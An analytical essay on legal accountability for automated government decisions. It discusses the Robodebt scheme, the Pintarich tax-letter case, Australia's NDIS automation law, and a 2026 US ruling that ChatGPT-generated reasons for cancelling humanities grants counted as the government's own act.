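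She found that the secretary of Human Services had done "nothing of substance" after receiving information about the scheme's illegality. She also found that the departments' in-house lawyers had been "remarkably passive". Many of them worked on the scheme but paid little attention to the sections of the Social Security Act that govern entitlement and debt.

The robodebt royal commission's final report views junior staff more favourably than their superiors. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) highlights Tenille Collins, an assistant director who worried in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups. Her director shared the concern but felt time pressure to push the proposal forward. Other public servants, whom the report does not name, felt silenced, and some left the public service. The staff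 closest to the claimants had little control, but the inquiry put most of the blame on those above them, so robodebt is a poor example of a moral crumple zone.

### Who paid, and who was punished

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* that the NACC declined to investigate in June 2024, saying the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct. The NACC did open an investigation in April 2025.

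The result came on 11 March 2026. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and made no such finding against the other four, including Morrison. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials during preparation of the 2015 Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, during a 2017 inquiry into the scheme. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the NACC blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to notice that the advice he received was misleading.

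Wilson's conduct may have mattered a great deal. Figures in the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission add up to about 1.15 million reviews of individuals, roughly four in five of them from early 2017 onwards. An ombudsman with accurate information might have stopped many of those reviews, though the departments could have ignored a critical report.

The NACC did not refer either official to prosecutors because it judged that there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. A criminal court could not hear key admissions that witnesses had made to the NACC's own investigators. Accountability can therefore conflict with liability, since the rules that get an official to explain what happened may also keep the explanation out of a trial. Disciplinary action went somewhat further, with the Australian Public Service Commission finding in 2024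 that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service code of conduct a total of 97 times. The Greens still complained that the scheme's "architects" had "walked away scot-free" (The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026)).

The public paid for the robodebt compensation. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement that gives about 125,000 people a share of A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the value of the unlawful debts. In September the government announced legislation to exempt the payments from tax and benefit income tests. Claimants are due to receive them before the end of 2026, according to AAP's *Compensation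 payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

A staff member at Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, alleged in July 2026 that she had been mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission (Neilson (2026), in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*). The dispute is still open, but if she is right, she helped to establish who was responsible and has suffered more personally than some of the people who avoided responsibility.

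Bovens and Zouridis explain the adoption of Robodebt better than Hood does. A large, centralised agency already had the data, and the scheme entered the budget as a savings measure. People who never met a claimant made the important choice to treat a year's income as 26 equal parts. But they were managers and policy officials more than programmers, which supports the 2020 version of the theory.

Hood's account fits the later events better. Using claimants' information against them matches the form of denial that Hood and colleagues call "counter-attack". More than three years passed between the Ombudsman's investigation and Morrison's apology, compared with two to three weeks in the exam cases. Exam results reach a whole year group at once and the parents complain together, whereas Robodebt letters went to people one at a time, and many probably assumed the mistake was their own.

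### Whether the public blames officials less

An official who follows an algorithm may hope to be blamed less for a mistake. Legal scholars have worried that this will happen, and that officials who reject good advice will get extra blame for it. Researchers tested both ideas in preregistered experiments with Americans in 2021 and 2022.

The first experiment pooled two samples, of 923 and 1,842 people. Each participant read about a judge who put a repeat drunk driver on probation. The driver then killed a pedestrian. In one version the judge decided alone. In the others the judge had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either followed advice to grant probation or rejected advice to imprison the driver. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they blamed the judge.

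Participants blamed a judge who received an algorithm's advice more than one who decided alone, by 9% of the scale when the judge followed the advice and by about 6% when the judge rejected it. These effects are small, at less than one point out of ten (standardised effects across the advice conditions ran from 0.16 to 0.28). Blame did not differ significantly between advice from software and advice from a person. Participants also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge.

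A second experiment, with 1,423 people, found smaller differences in the same direction, but they were not statistically significant. The safest reading is that the algorithm had little effect on blame either way. Some evidence suggested that participants thought a judge who followed the algorithm had given up a duty to use personal judgment, although the researchers treated that explanation with caution. When the judge rejected the algorithm, the participants who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted them least.

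This judge's situation is very different from a benefits agency's. People expect judges to think for themselves, and this judge's mistake was leniency, which led to a pedestrian's death. A wrongly refused claim is less visible, and there may be nobody who knows who signed it. The experiments did not cover a minister several levels above the decision, or a system like Robodebt, in which many cases had no individual decision-maker for the public to picture.

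Officials may also act on a false belief about blame. Alex Albright, an economist who studied bail decisions in Kentucky, found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. Albright suggests this is because judges expect to be blamed less for a mistake if the algorithm recommended the decision. If so, a tool can change what officials do even when it wouldn't protect them from blame.

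In a survey covering predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement, people rated fully automated decisions as the least fair and machine predictions with a lot of human involvement as the fairest. This gives an agency a reason to include a person in the process for the sake of appearances, whether or not that person catches any errors.

### Whether automation makes responsibility clearer

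Some scholars think automation should make blame harder to shift, because software runs on rules that someone wrote down and can log every case, while a caseworker's reasons may be unrecorded. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) suggests that generative AI may make officials' decisions better informed and more traceable, because officials question the system and refine its answers. The paper's argument is mainly conceptual, and it also warns that AI can fragment responsibility among the people involved.

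Robodebt offers some support for the hopeful view. The department had used the same formula throughout, so a ruling on its legality affected every debt that depended on it, and the government could find and cancel those debts together. If hundreds of caseworkers had each misjudged people's income in their own way, someone would have had to reopen the files one by one.

A written rule does not show who approved it or what they knew. The averaging formula fits in one sentence, but the Royal Commission needed 115 witnesses and 303 hours of hearings to establish how it became policy, and the government handed over more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The facts that decided who was to blame were in briefings, unfinished drafts and conversations between departments, which even a perfect log of the software's calculations would not have contained.

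The rules that an automated system applies are not always easy to recover. Zouridis and colleagues describe two Dutch systems that, in the mid-2010s, decided about 77% of child benefit cases and about 90% of income tax cases without a person. The decision rules in both were "virtually untraceable", even for IT experts, because staff had been adding to the old software for years. With a language model, an agency can store each prompt and answer, but there is no written rule to recover.

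Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that governments keep checking outputs when the decisions that matter were made earlier, in the choice of objectives and data. His main example is an imaginary city, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. Robodebt is a real example, in which a reviewer who checked the arithmetic on each debt would have found it correct because the fault lay in those earlier decisions.

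Bovens and Zouridis proposed in 2002 that agencies put their decision trees online so that citizens and interest groups could challenge the designers' reading of the law. In 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission similarly recommended that governments open the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to independent experts. Publication would probably have helped with Robodebt, since a welfare lawyer could have quickly seen the flaw in "divide by 26". But it would not have revealed that Social Services already had advice against the method.

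## Who must make a public decision in law

A legislature usually gives a power to a particular office, such as a minister, a tax commissioner or a licensing board. In common-law countries, whoever holds that office must use the power personally or through someone with lawful authority to act for them. If somebody else actually makes the decision, a court can set it aside, even if it was sensible. Citizens can therefore challenge an AI compliance judgment because the wrong person or system made it, as well as because it was mistaken. For example, a claimant who cannot prove that the software misread her wages may be able to show that the official named on her letter never considered them.

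### Delegation, dictation and fettering

Officials usually break this rule in one of three ways. One is unlawful delegation, which means passing the power to someone the statute does not allow to hold it. In 1953 the English Court of Appeal held that the suspensions of some London dockers had no legal effect because a port manager had imposed them, but the power to discipline dockers belonged to a board.

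An official "acts under dictation" when they hold a power in name but obey someone else in using it. In a 1970 English case, the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel from farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

"Fettering" means applying a policy so rigidly that the official no longer considers the individual case. A British ministry refused to pay investment grants on items costing less than £25, which excluded a gas company that had spent over £4 million on cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords accepted the policy in 1970 because the ministry was willing to listen to arguments for an exception.

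Fettering fits software most closely, because a coded rule treats every case it covers alike. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) cites a warning from the New South Wales Ombudsman that a system's outputs are unlawful if it leads officials to stop exercising a discretion that the statute gave them. The Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells officials planning legislation that Senate committees will look for this risk. Its examples of discretionary decisions include whether a person is "fit and proper" or has made "reasonable efforts". Fettering does not help a citizen where the statute gives the official no discretion. Robodebt's averaging formula was unlawful regardless of how attentively anyone applied it.

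The other two breaches, delegation and dictation, fit less well. A delegate is normally a person who can answer for how they use a power, which a program cannot do. Dictation requires someone to give the orders, and a court would probably decide that this was the manager who told staff to accept the software's output, not the software. HUD employees who had to defend each disagreement with SweetREX in writing faced this kind of pressure, but they could still disagree.

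Haim asks whether a US unemployment agency's AI tool could bind the officials who decide claims. If it does, the agency may have to adopt the tool as a formal rule, after publishing a proposal and inviting comments. The agency can skip those steps if the tool only guides officials. Haim considers it unclear what makes an algorithm binding, so an agency has a good reason to call its tool advisory however staff use it.

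### Why courts seldom learn who decided

In 1943 the Court of Appeal held that an official's decision is, in law, the minister's own. Carltona, a British food manufacturer, had challenged the wartime requisition of its factory on the ground that a civil servant had made the decision. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally, and that they answer to Parliament for the officials they choose. Some decisions still require the minister personally. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s, because the Northern Ireland secretary had not himself considered the order detaining him.

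Whether *Carltona* extends to software is unsettled. Lord Greene's point about workload would easily apply to software, but his point about responsibility would not, because a minister cannot discipline a program the way they can a careless official.

American law has a stricter principle but enforces it weakly. Livestock traders in Kansas City complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their maximum charges without considering the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936) the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could collect and summarise the evidence, but the person deciding had to weigh it. The traders' lawyers later questioned the Secretary at trial about how he had studied the record. When the dispute returned to the Court in 1941, the Court said that this questioning should never have happened, and compared it to cross-examining a judge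 about a judgment. Courts have since allowed such questions mainly where there is strong evidence of bad faith, or where the agency left no adequate explanation of its decision.

Courts also apply a "presumption of regularity", assuming that officials have done their duty properly until someone produces clear evidence otherwise. Without this presumption, an agency might have to prove every step of every routine decision.

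Each doctrine is reasonable, but together they protect a reviewer who approves a refusal without opening the file. The minister's name on the letter does not show who looked at the case. The court assumes that somebody did, and the claimant usually cannot question the reviewer to find out. The claimant would need internal records, such as a log of how long the file was open, and may need some evidence of a problem before a court will order the agency to hand them over. Language models make it harder to tell whether anybody read the file, because they can write in seconds the kind of detailed letter, fitted to the case, that used to be fair evidence that somebody had.

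### The Pintarich letter

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a letter that the responsible official had not read. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late, and by November 2014 he owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to waive all the interest. The statute gave the power to waive interest to the Commissioner of Taxation, who had delegated it to a deputy commissioner. Ian Celantano, a tax officer, was authorised to use it in the deputy's name.

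Celantano discussed the debt with Pintarich by telephone. Pintarich recalled hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to show his bank. Celantano's note instead recorded that Pintarich had to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Celantano then entered some details into a template, and a computer system produced a letter over the deputy commissioner's name. The letter requested A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure" as "inclusive" of an estimated interest charge. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out, and could not later explain how that sentence got in.

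The bank lent the money based on the letter, and Pintarich paid on time. In May 2015 the tax office refused to waive most of the interest and asked for another A$344,604.90. It later told him it had sent the first letter in error, and in 2016 it waived part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already used its power to waive interest when it sent the first letter and could not decide the matter again.

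All three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that this payment would clear the whole debt. Pintarich still lost, by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive the interest required a "mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed he could not waive more than A$75,000. Nobody else had considered the request.

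The majority took this test from a 1999 refugee case in which a tribunal member had signed a decision shortly before new submissions arrived. Nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind; the dispute was over whether he could still change it. Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought the test a poor guide to whether a decision existed at all. He would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal work and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Kerr saw no difference between this case and one in which Celantano dictated a letter and signed it without checking for mistakes, which would still have been a decision. He added that automated systems already make many government decisions without prior human thought, so the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

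The majority's approach stops a stray sentence in a template from costing the public more than A$300,000. But Kerr noted that the law sometimes lets an agency retake a decision that rested on a serious legal error. The tax office chose not to argue this. If it had, the court could have examined the mistake instead of what Celantano had been thinking.

The letter therefore bound nobody, because the deputy commissioner whose name it bore had not considered the request and Celantano had not decided it. The tax office could disown the letter even after a bank had relied on it. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair, and that people might be unable to rely on official letters, but thought such a situation "unlikely to arise very often". That prediction was doubtful in 2018, as Kerr pointed out, and is harder to defend now that software can draft letters by the thousand. The test also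 gives the agency an advantage in proof, because the tax office could call Celantano to testify about his thinking, while a citizen who suspects that nobody thought about her refusal has no such witness.

The ruling is narrower than it first appears. The majority accepted that its test might not suit every issue, and it distinguished earlier cases about whether a person had a "decision" to appeal against. A machine-produced refusal may therefore still be open to review. Pintarich also tried to argue that the letter formed a contract, or that the office could not go back on a promise he had relied on. The court refused to hear these arguments because he raised them too late. It also found no need to rule on his use of the presumption of regularity, which would have helped a citizen in this case.

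### Laws that make the output an official's decision

A legislature can avoid the *Pintarich* problem with a "deeming provision", which treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official. Since 1998, British benefits law has let a computer make the Secretary of State's decisions, as long as an officer is responsible for operating it. By 2024, Australia had 46 provisions allowing computers to make administrative decisions, according to Brennan and colleagues.

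A new Australian law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, goes further than those. Parliament passed it on 19 August 2026 (NDIS, 2026). Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly let software exercise discretion. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme may arrange for a program to exercise discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form "a state of mind". The law then treats the result as the chief executive's own act "for all purposes". The agency processes over 660,000 claims a day, so no person could consider each one.

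Before a program can make a judgement that requires a state of mind, the chief executive must publish a decision tree for that judgement. The tree sets out objective circumstances in which the answer is always yes or always no, and a person decides any other case. For instance, the program might approve a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and fits a disabled person's plan. The chief executive does the thinking once, when approving the tree. Parliament has in effect authorised a limited form of fettering, on condition that the agency publishes the rule. Brennan and colleagues object that disabled people's needs seldom fit such categories.

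The chief executive must take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the program does only what a person could lawfully have done, and the agency's decision notices must state that a program took the action. These safeguards are weak in one respect, because breaching either duty does not make the decision invalid. The department's reason is that people depend on thousands of automated payments a day and need to know that the payments are valid. Existing rights of appeal remain, and a court can still find a decision unlawful on other grounds. The Senate amended the bill again in August, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no change to the automation rules.

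Germany has a stricter rule. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may fully automate a decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Discretion here includes both choosing what to do, such as whether to order the demolition of an illegally built garage, and legally protected latitude in assessing something, such as an examiner has when marking an essay. Section 35a does not govern tax and social security, the two fields where mass automated decisions are most common. Separate rules there allow authorities to automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

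### Australia's unfinished reform

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require agencies to tell people when automation decided an outcome, and would let humans override it. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government was unlikely to support the bill and was still consulting on its own version.

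The NDIS law extends automation, but the Senate has passed a bill to restrict it in aged care. Assessors collect information about an older person's needs, and a mandatory tool sets the level of funding, which the assessors cannot override. iTnews reported 834 requests for internal review of the tool's decisions, some from people who were classified for less support even though their health had worsened. Under the Senate's bill, the tool would support assessors' judgment without replacing it, but the lower house had not passed the bill by July.

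Australians often cannot tell which agencies automate decisions. The information commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 agencies with authority to do so and found that only four disclosed using automation. From 10 December 2026, according to Mondaq, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies when a program makes or "substantially shapes" decisions that significantly affect people. The phrase "substantially shapes" can cover decisions that an official signs. But a privacy policy describes an agency's general practice, so a claimant cannot learn from it whether anyone read her file.

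### Five hundred refusals in a day

Suppose a statute provides that a benefits agency "may refuse" a late claim after considering the claimant's reasons for the delay. An AI system processes each late claim and drafts a refusal with reasons. An official with full legal authority signs 500 of these refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day without changing any, which allows 54 seconds for each if she takes no breaks.

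A challenge for unlawful delegation would probably fail, because the official holds the power and signed every letter. Dictation would be a good argument if her manager had told her to accept every draft, and a weaker one if he had only set a target of 500. Fettering is the most promising argument. Because the statute uses the word "may", she has to consider whether to make an exception, and she made none. If the statute had imposed a fixed deadline with no exceptions, she would have had nothing to consider, and a claimant could argue only that the agency had got the date wrong.

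A claimant with only one letter can prove very little of this. Fifty-four seconds might be enough for a simple case, and under *Morgan* the official may rely on a summary that someone else prepared, although it is unsettled whether this extends to summaries prepared by software. The whole batch is much better evidence. If an audit of earlier work had found that 2% of the drafts were wrong, about ten of these 500 should be wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that none of the drafts is wrong is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 24,000, so an official who changed nothing almost certainly missed some. Careful people also miss errors, so this does not prove that she never looked, but together with the 54 seconds it might be enough to overcome the presumption of regularity. An ombudsman, an auditor or a lawyer acting for many claimants could obtain such figures more easily than a single claimant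 could.

On the *Pintarich* majority's test, whether the letters are decisions depends on whether the official reached a conclusion on each claim. If she read each draft and agreed with it, she made 500 decisions. If she signed them unread because she trusted the system, a court might find that she had reached no conclusion on any of them. The 500 claims would then still be undecided, months after the claimants thought they had received decisions. Kerr's approach would serve the claimants better, because each letter would count as a decision and a court could quash it for fettering of discretion.

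Data protection law has a separate test of whether her involvement was meaningful. But her signature may let the agency avoid the rules on full automation. Under section 35a, a German authority could not fully automate these refusals, because the word "may" confers discretion. Under a law like the NDIS one, the agency would have to publish its decision tree and inform each claimant that a program had decided. Neither set of rules clearly applies once an official signs. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing notes that a program which only assists a decision-maker generally needs no statutory authority.

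## Whether a machine's output counts as the government's own act

In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a US federal court ruled on 7 May 2026 that ChatGPT's answers counted as the government's own. The endowment, which funds research, museums and archives, had cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million in April 2025. Judge Colleen McMahon found that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had used ChatGPT to justify many of the cancellations. She rejected a version of an argument that an agency might make if its AI compliance judgment proves unlawful, namely that the software made the judgment and no official did.

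### How DOGE chose the grants

Congress gave the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chair, who must normally first receive advice from a council of mostly private citizens. The agency had almost never taken a grant back. Adam Wolfson, a senior official, could recall only "a couple" of terminations in about two decades, and the examples he remembered involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

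In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), a loose label for efforts to include groups that have historically been excluded. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant awarded since January 2021 high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection to DEI and related subjects, but this review did not itself cancel any grants.

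Two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then looked for more grants to cancel among those staff had rated "N/A", and used ChatGPT to find reasons.

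His prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a "yes" or "no" followed by an explanation, all in less than 120 characters. He pasted the short description of a grant from the staff spreadsheet below the prompt. He did not define DEI, and later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

Almost any history project relates "at all" to some group of people. ChatGPT answered "yes" for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, because the project celebrated the period's architecture and culture, and for a whaling exhibit whose description included the word "inclusive". It also answered "yes" for discussions about Chinese American veterans, but "no" for a reading programme for veterans in West Texas. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have given the answers it inferred Fox wanted. Nobody tested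 this, and the broad question and missing definition could explain many of the odd results on their own.

Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in spreadsheets with a yes/no column and one headed "DEI Rationale". DOGE's final lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years escaped cancellation, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

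Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, writes that DOGE adopted ChatGPT's outputs as the basis for ending more than 1,400 grants. According to the opinion, only 1,057 grants were marked as DEI. DOGE listed roughly 420 others without the label, and McMahon found that it cancelled such grants because the Biden administration had awarded them. Cavanaugh confirmed in testimony that a "yes" from ChatGPT was enough to end a grant, but DOGE could still end one after a "no". ChatGPT was therefore more useful to DOGE for supplying reasons than for choosing between grants.

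### Who said the decision was somebody else's

Michael McDonald, the acting chair, was the official with power over the grants. Nobody told him that Fox had used ChatGPT, and he later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for the purpose. On 1 April he emailed Fox to say there was "no justification" for cancelling a project if the stated rationale made clear that the project had no DEI component. He added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the termination notices, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from email addresses outside the agency.

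One version of the notice told grantees that their grant "materially fails to comply with the terms and conditions" of the agreement. Nobody at DOGE had checked whether any grantee had broken those terms. The notice mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so a scholar who received it could not have known how DOGE chose her grant.

Once the grantees sued, almost everyone involved had an account in which the decision belonged to someone or something else.

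| Who gave the account | What they said | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| McDonald, in April 2025 | The decision was DOGE's | He let DOGE use his name, and later testified that he was "the final decider" |
| An NEH director, writing to grantees | "This was not an agency decision" | The notices carried the agency's name and its acting chair's signature |
| Fox | ChatGPT's answers were an "intermediary step" | He could not point to a grant he had spared after disagreeing with an answer |
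| Government lawyers, on who decided | McDonald did | His email, and his inability to explain why some grants survived |
| Government lawyers, on the classifications | Any bias was ChatGPT's doing | Fox wrote the prompt and copied out the answers |
| The Solicitor General, in another case | DOGE's authority was "purely advisory" | DOGE overruled the acting chair |

Fox told McDonald in March that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and called the message a "time pressure tactic".

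The government's lawyers made two arguments that together would have left nobody accountable for the classifications. They said the decision-maker was a man who did not know where the reasons came from, and they attributed the reasons to a program that cannot answer to a court.

### Why ChatGPT's answers were the government's

McMahon started with what DOGE had done before ChatGPT produced anything. DOGE had selected the tool, and Fox had written the prompt, which set the criterion of whether a grant related at all to DEI. DOGE then adopted the results when Fox copied ChatGPT's reasons word for word into the lists he used to select grants. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed whether the reasons made sense.

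Her other reason, which would apply even if ChatGPT were treated as an outside adviser, was that Fox agreed with its output. Asked about a documentary on Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour, he testified that ChatGPT had classified it correctly because it was about "marginalized female voices during the Holocaust".

The classifications were therefore "the Government's own for constitutional purposes", and ChatGPT was not an "independent, intervening actor". In some areas of law, a separate person's free choice can break the causal link between one party's conduct and the resulting harm. The judge refused to treat a chatbot as such a person. She compared the government to lawyers who file briefs citing cases that an AI system made up, and who have mostly accepted their punishment instead of blaming the software.

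The opinion does not rank these facts or explain what would happen if one were missing. Its most general statement is that AI-generated classifications become the government's own when the government adopts them as part of its official actions. That test depends only on adoption, which seems right. An agency that buys a tool but discards its answers has not acted on them. If an agency copied a consultant's discriminatory list, however, it could not excuse itself by saying that the consultant wrote it.

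*Pintarich*, the case of the Australian tax office's unread letter, was about whether a valid decision existed. In the NEH case, the cancellations had clearly happened, and the question was whether the government was responsible for the reasons behind them. A court can therefore hold the government responsible for a machine's reasons even if no authorized official made a decision.

### Three grounds of judgment, and a claim left undecided

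McMahon granted summary judgment on three grounds, deciding the case without a trial because the important facts were not in genuine dispute.

The first was freedom of speech. NEH grants pay for scholars' own expression, and the government may not withdraw such funding because it dislikes the viewpoint or associates the work with a political opponent. It did not matter whether ChatGPT had labelled a grant correctly, because DOGE had acted on what it believed the project expressed. The owners of the Dutch colonial house therefore had as good a claim as anyone whose project did promote DEI.

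Her second ground was equal protection. Fox's search terms and ChatGPT's reasons sorted projects by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics. For example, ChatGPT marked a film about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans in the 1870s, as DEI because the event had affected "Black civil rights". Fox admitted he had done nothing to make sure ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race.

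The third ground was that DOGE had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. Congress had given it no authority over NEH grants, and a presidential order could not supply any. This resembles unlawful delegation, but the cancellations would have been unlawful on this ground even if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application themselves without using AI.

The judge expressly left undecided a fourth claim, that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious". Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's action on that basis if the agency had no reasoned explanation for it. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), one of the plaintiffs, nevertheless announced that it had won "on all counts". In July 2025, the judge had found that a claim under the Act was likely to succeed, but only to the extent that it rested on the free speech violation.

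The judge left the claim under the Act undecided because of a dispute about which court should hear it. The Court of Federal Claims handles most large contract claims against the US government, and two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 suggested that some challenges to cancelled grants belong there. The Authors Guild, which had brought a parallel case with several grantees, conceded that these orders appeared to bar its claim under the Act. The constitutional claims were enough to win the same remedy, so she decided to wait for the Supreme Court.

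This limits how useful the case is to other people, because most mistaken compliance judgments involve neither censorship nor discrimination. If a benefits agency refused a claim because a chatbot had misread a payslip, the claimant could cite the ruling to argue that the misreading was the agency's own, but not to show that relying on an untested chatbot was unlawful in itself.

### What the first record left out

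American courts usually review an agency's action on the "administrative record", the documents the agency considered in making its decision. The government initially filed 27 documents, none of which showed who had selected the grants, by what criteria, or that AI had been used.

The plaintiffs wanted discovery, the process in which each side must hand over documents and let its witnesses be questioned. The government argued that the case should be confined to the record. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the judge disagreed in September 2025 because this was mainly a free speech case. In December she ruled that the record was incomplete and the government also had to produce DOGE's material. The government produced about 3,700 more documents in January 2026 and withheld another 96, which she ordered it to release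 in February.

In July 2025, before discovery, McMahon concluded that the plaintiffs were not yet likely to win on the claim that DOGE lacked authority. By May 2026, the emails and testimony were so clear that she decided the same claim in their favour without a trial. She also found that the court had received misrepresentations about whether the first record was complete.

The plaintiffs were lucky that Fox had kept a spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers, whose wording tied cancellations directly to race and viewpoint. Ascher observes that such direct proof of motive is extremely rare in constitutional cases. An official who typed the same questions into a phone and kept only a list of grant numbers would have left much less evidence. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had also used Signal, a messaging app, and some messages had been automatically deleted. The judge refused to penalise the government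 for the deletions, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence.

Many claimants would never reach the question of whether an AI output counts as the government's own act. Someone with no constitutional claim may have to rely on whatever record the agency files, and the presumption of regularity makes it harder to argue that something is missing. If the record omits the AI output, the claimant may never learn of it, and a rule attributing it to the government would be of little help.

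### A supplier's hidden criteria

Suppose an agency buys a system that scores grantees on how likely they are to misuse public money, then cancels the grants of those with the worst scores. The agency wrote no prompt, and the supplier chose the criteria and keeps them secret, even from the agency.

Under the opinion's general statement, the scores would still be the government's because the agency adopted them. McMahon's treatment of race supports this conclusion, since she held the government to the race-based reasons ChatGPT supplied even though Fox never asked it to consider race. But Fox could read those reasons, and he endorsed some of them in testimony. The opinion does not discuss an agency that had no way of seeing the criteria, and a court might treat that case differently.

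Even if the court attributed the scores to the agency, the grantee would still have to prove what was wrong with them. If the system used race as an input, the agency would have classified people by race, and its good intentions would not lower the standard it had to meet. If the system used postcodes that tracked race, the grantee would generally have to prove a discriminatory purpose as well as an unequal effect. An agency that had never seen the criteria could plausibly deny such a purpose, and its ignorance of its own tool would then put it in a stronger legal position than Fox.

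### An official who changes one answer in twenty

Part of the case against DOGE was that nobody could find a chatbot answer that Fox had rejected. A contrasting hypothetical is an official who reviews 1,000 chatbot classifications and changes 50 of them.

The other 950 are still the agency's decisions. An official who reads an answer and agrees with it has adopted it more clearly than one who pastes it in unread. If the answer's reasoning is unlawful, agreeing with it makes the government's position worse, as Fox's testimony did. The review would help the agency if the official had applied a different, lawful test, such as whether each grantee had spent the money as promised, and could produce notes to prove it.

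The number of answers changed in a review is a poor measure of its quality. If 200 of 1,000 answers were wrong and the review made 50 changes, all of them corrections, 150 errors remain. If only 20 were wrong, at least 30 of the 50 changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Those 50 changes could still make it harder for people to sue as a group. McMahon allowed the Authors Guild case to proceed as a class action, so one ruling could cover grantees who had not sued. She did so partly because DOGE had put all the grants through one process "without any meaningful individualized review". An agency whose official had changed one answer in twenty could argue that each case depended on her individual judgment, so each claimant must sue separately. That argument would be weak if she had spent only a few seconds on each of the 950 answers she left unchanged. Even so, being able to make it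 gives an agency a reason to want some visible changes, whether or not they correct anything.

### Holding the state responsible without punishing a person

The judgment was against the government. The plaintiffs had sued Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald's successor only in their official capacities, and the court awarded no damages. It declared the cancellations unlawful, ordered the government to withdraw the notices and inform the grantees, and barred it from cancelling the grants again on similar grounds. The order did not require immediate payment.

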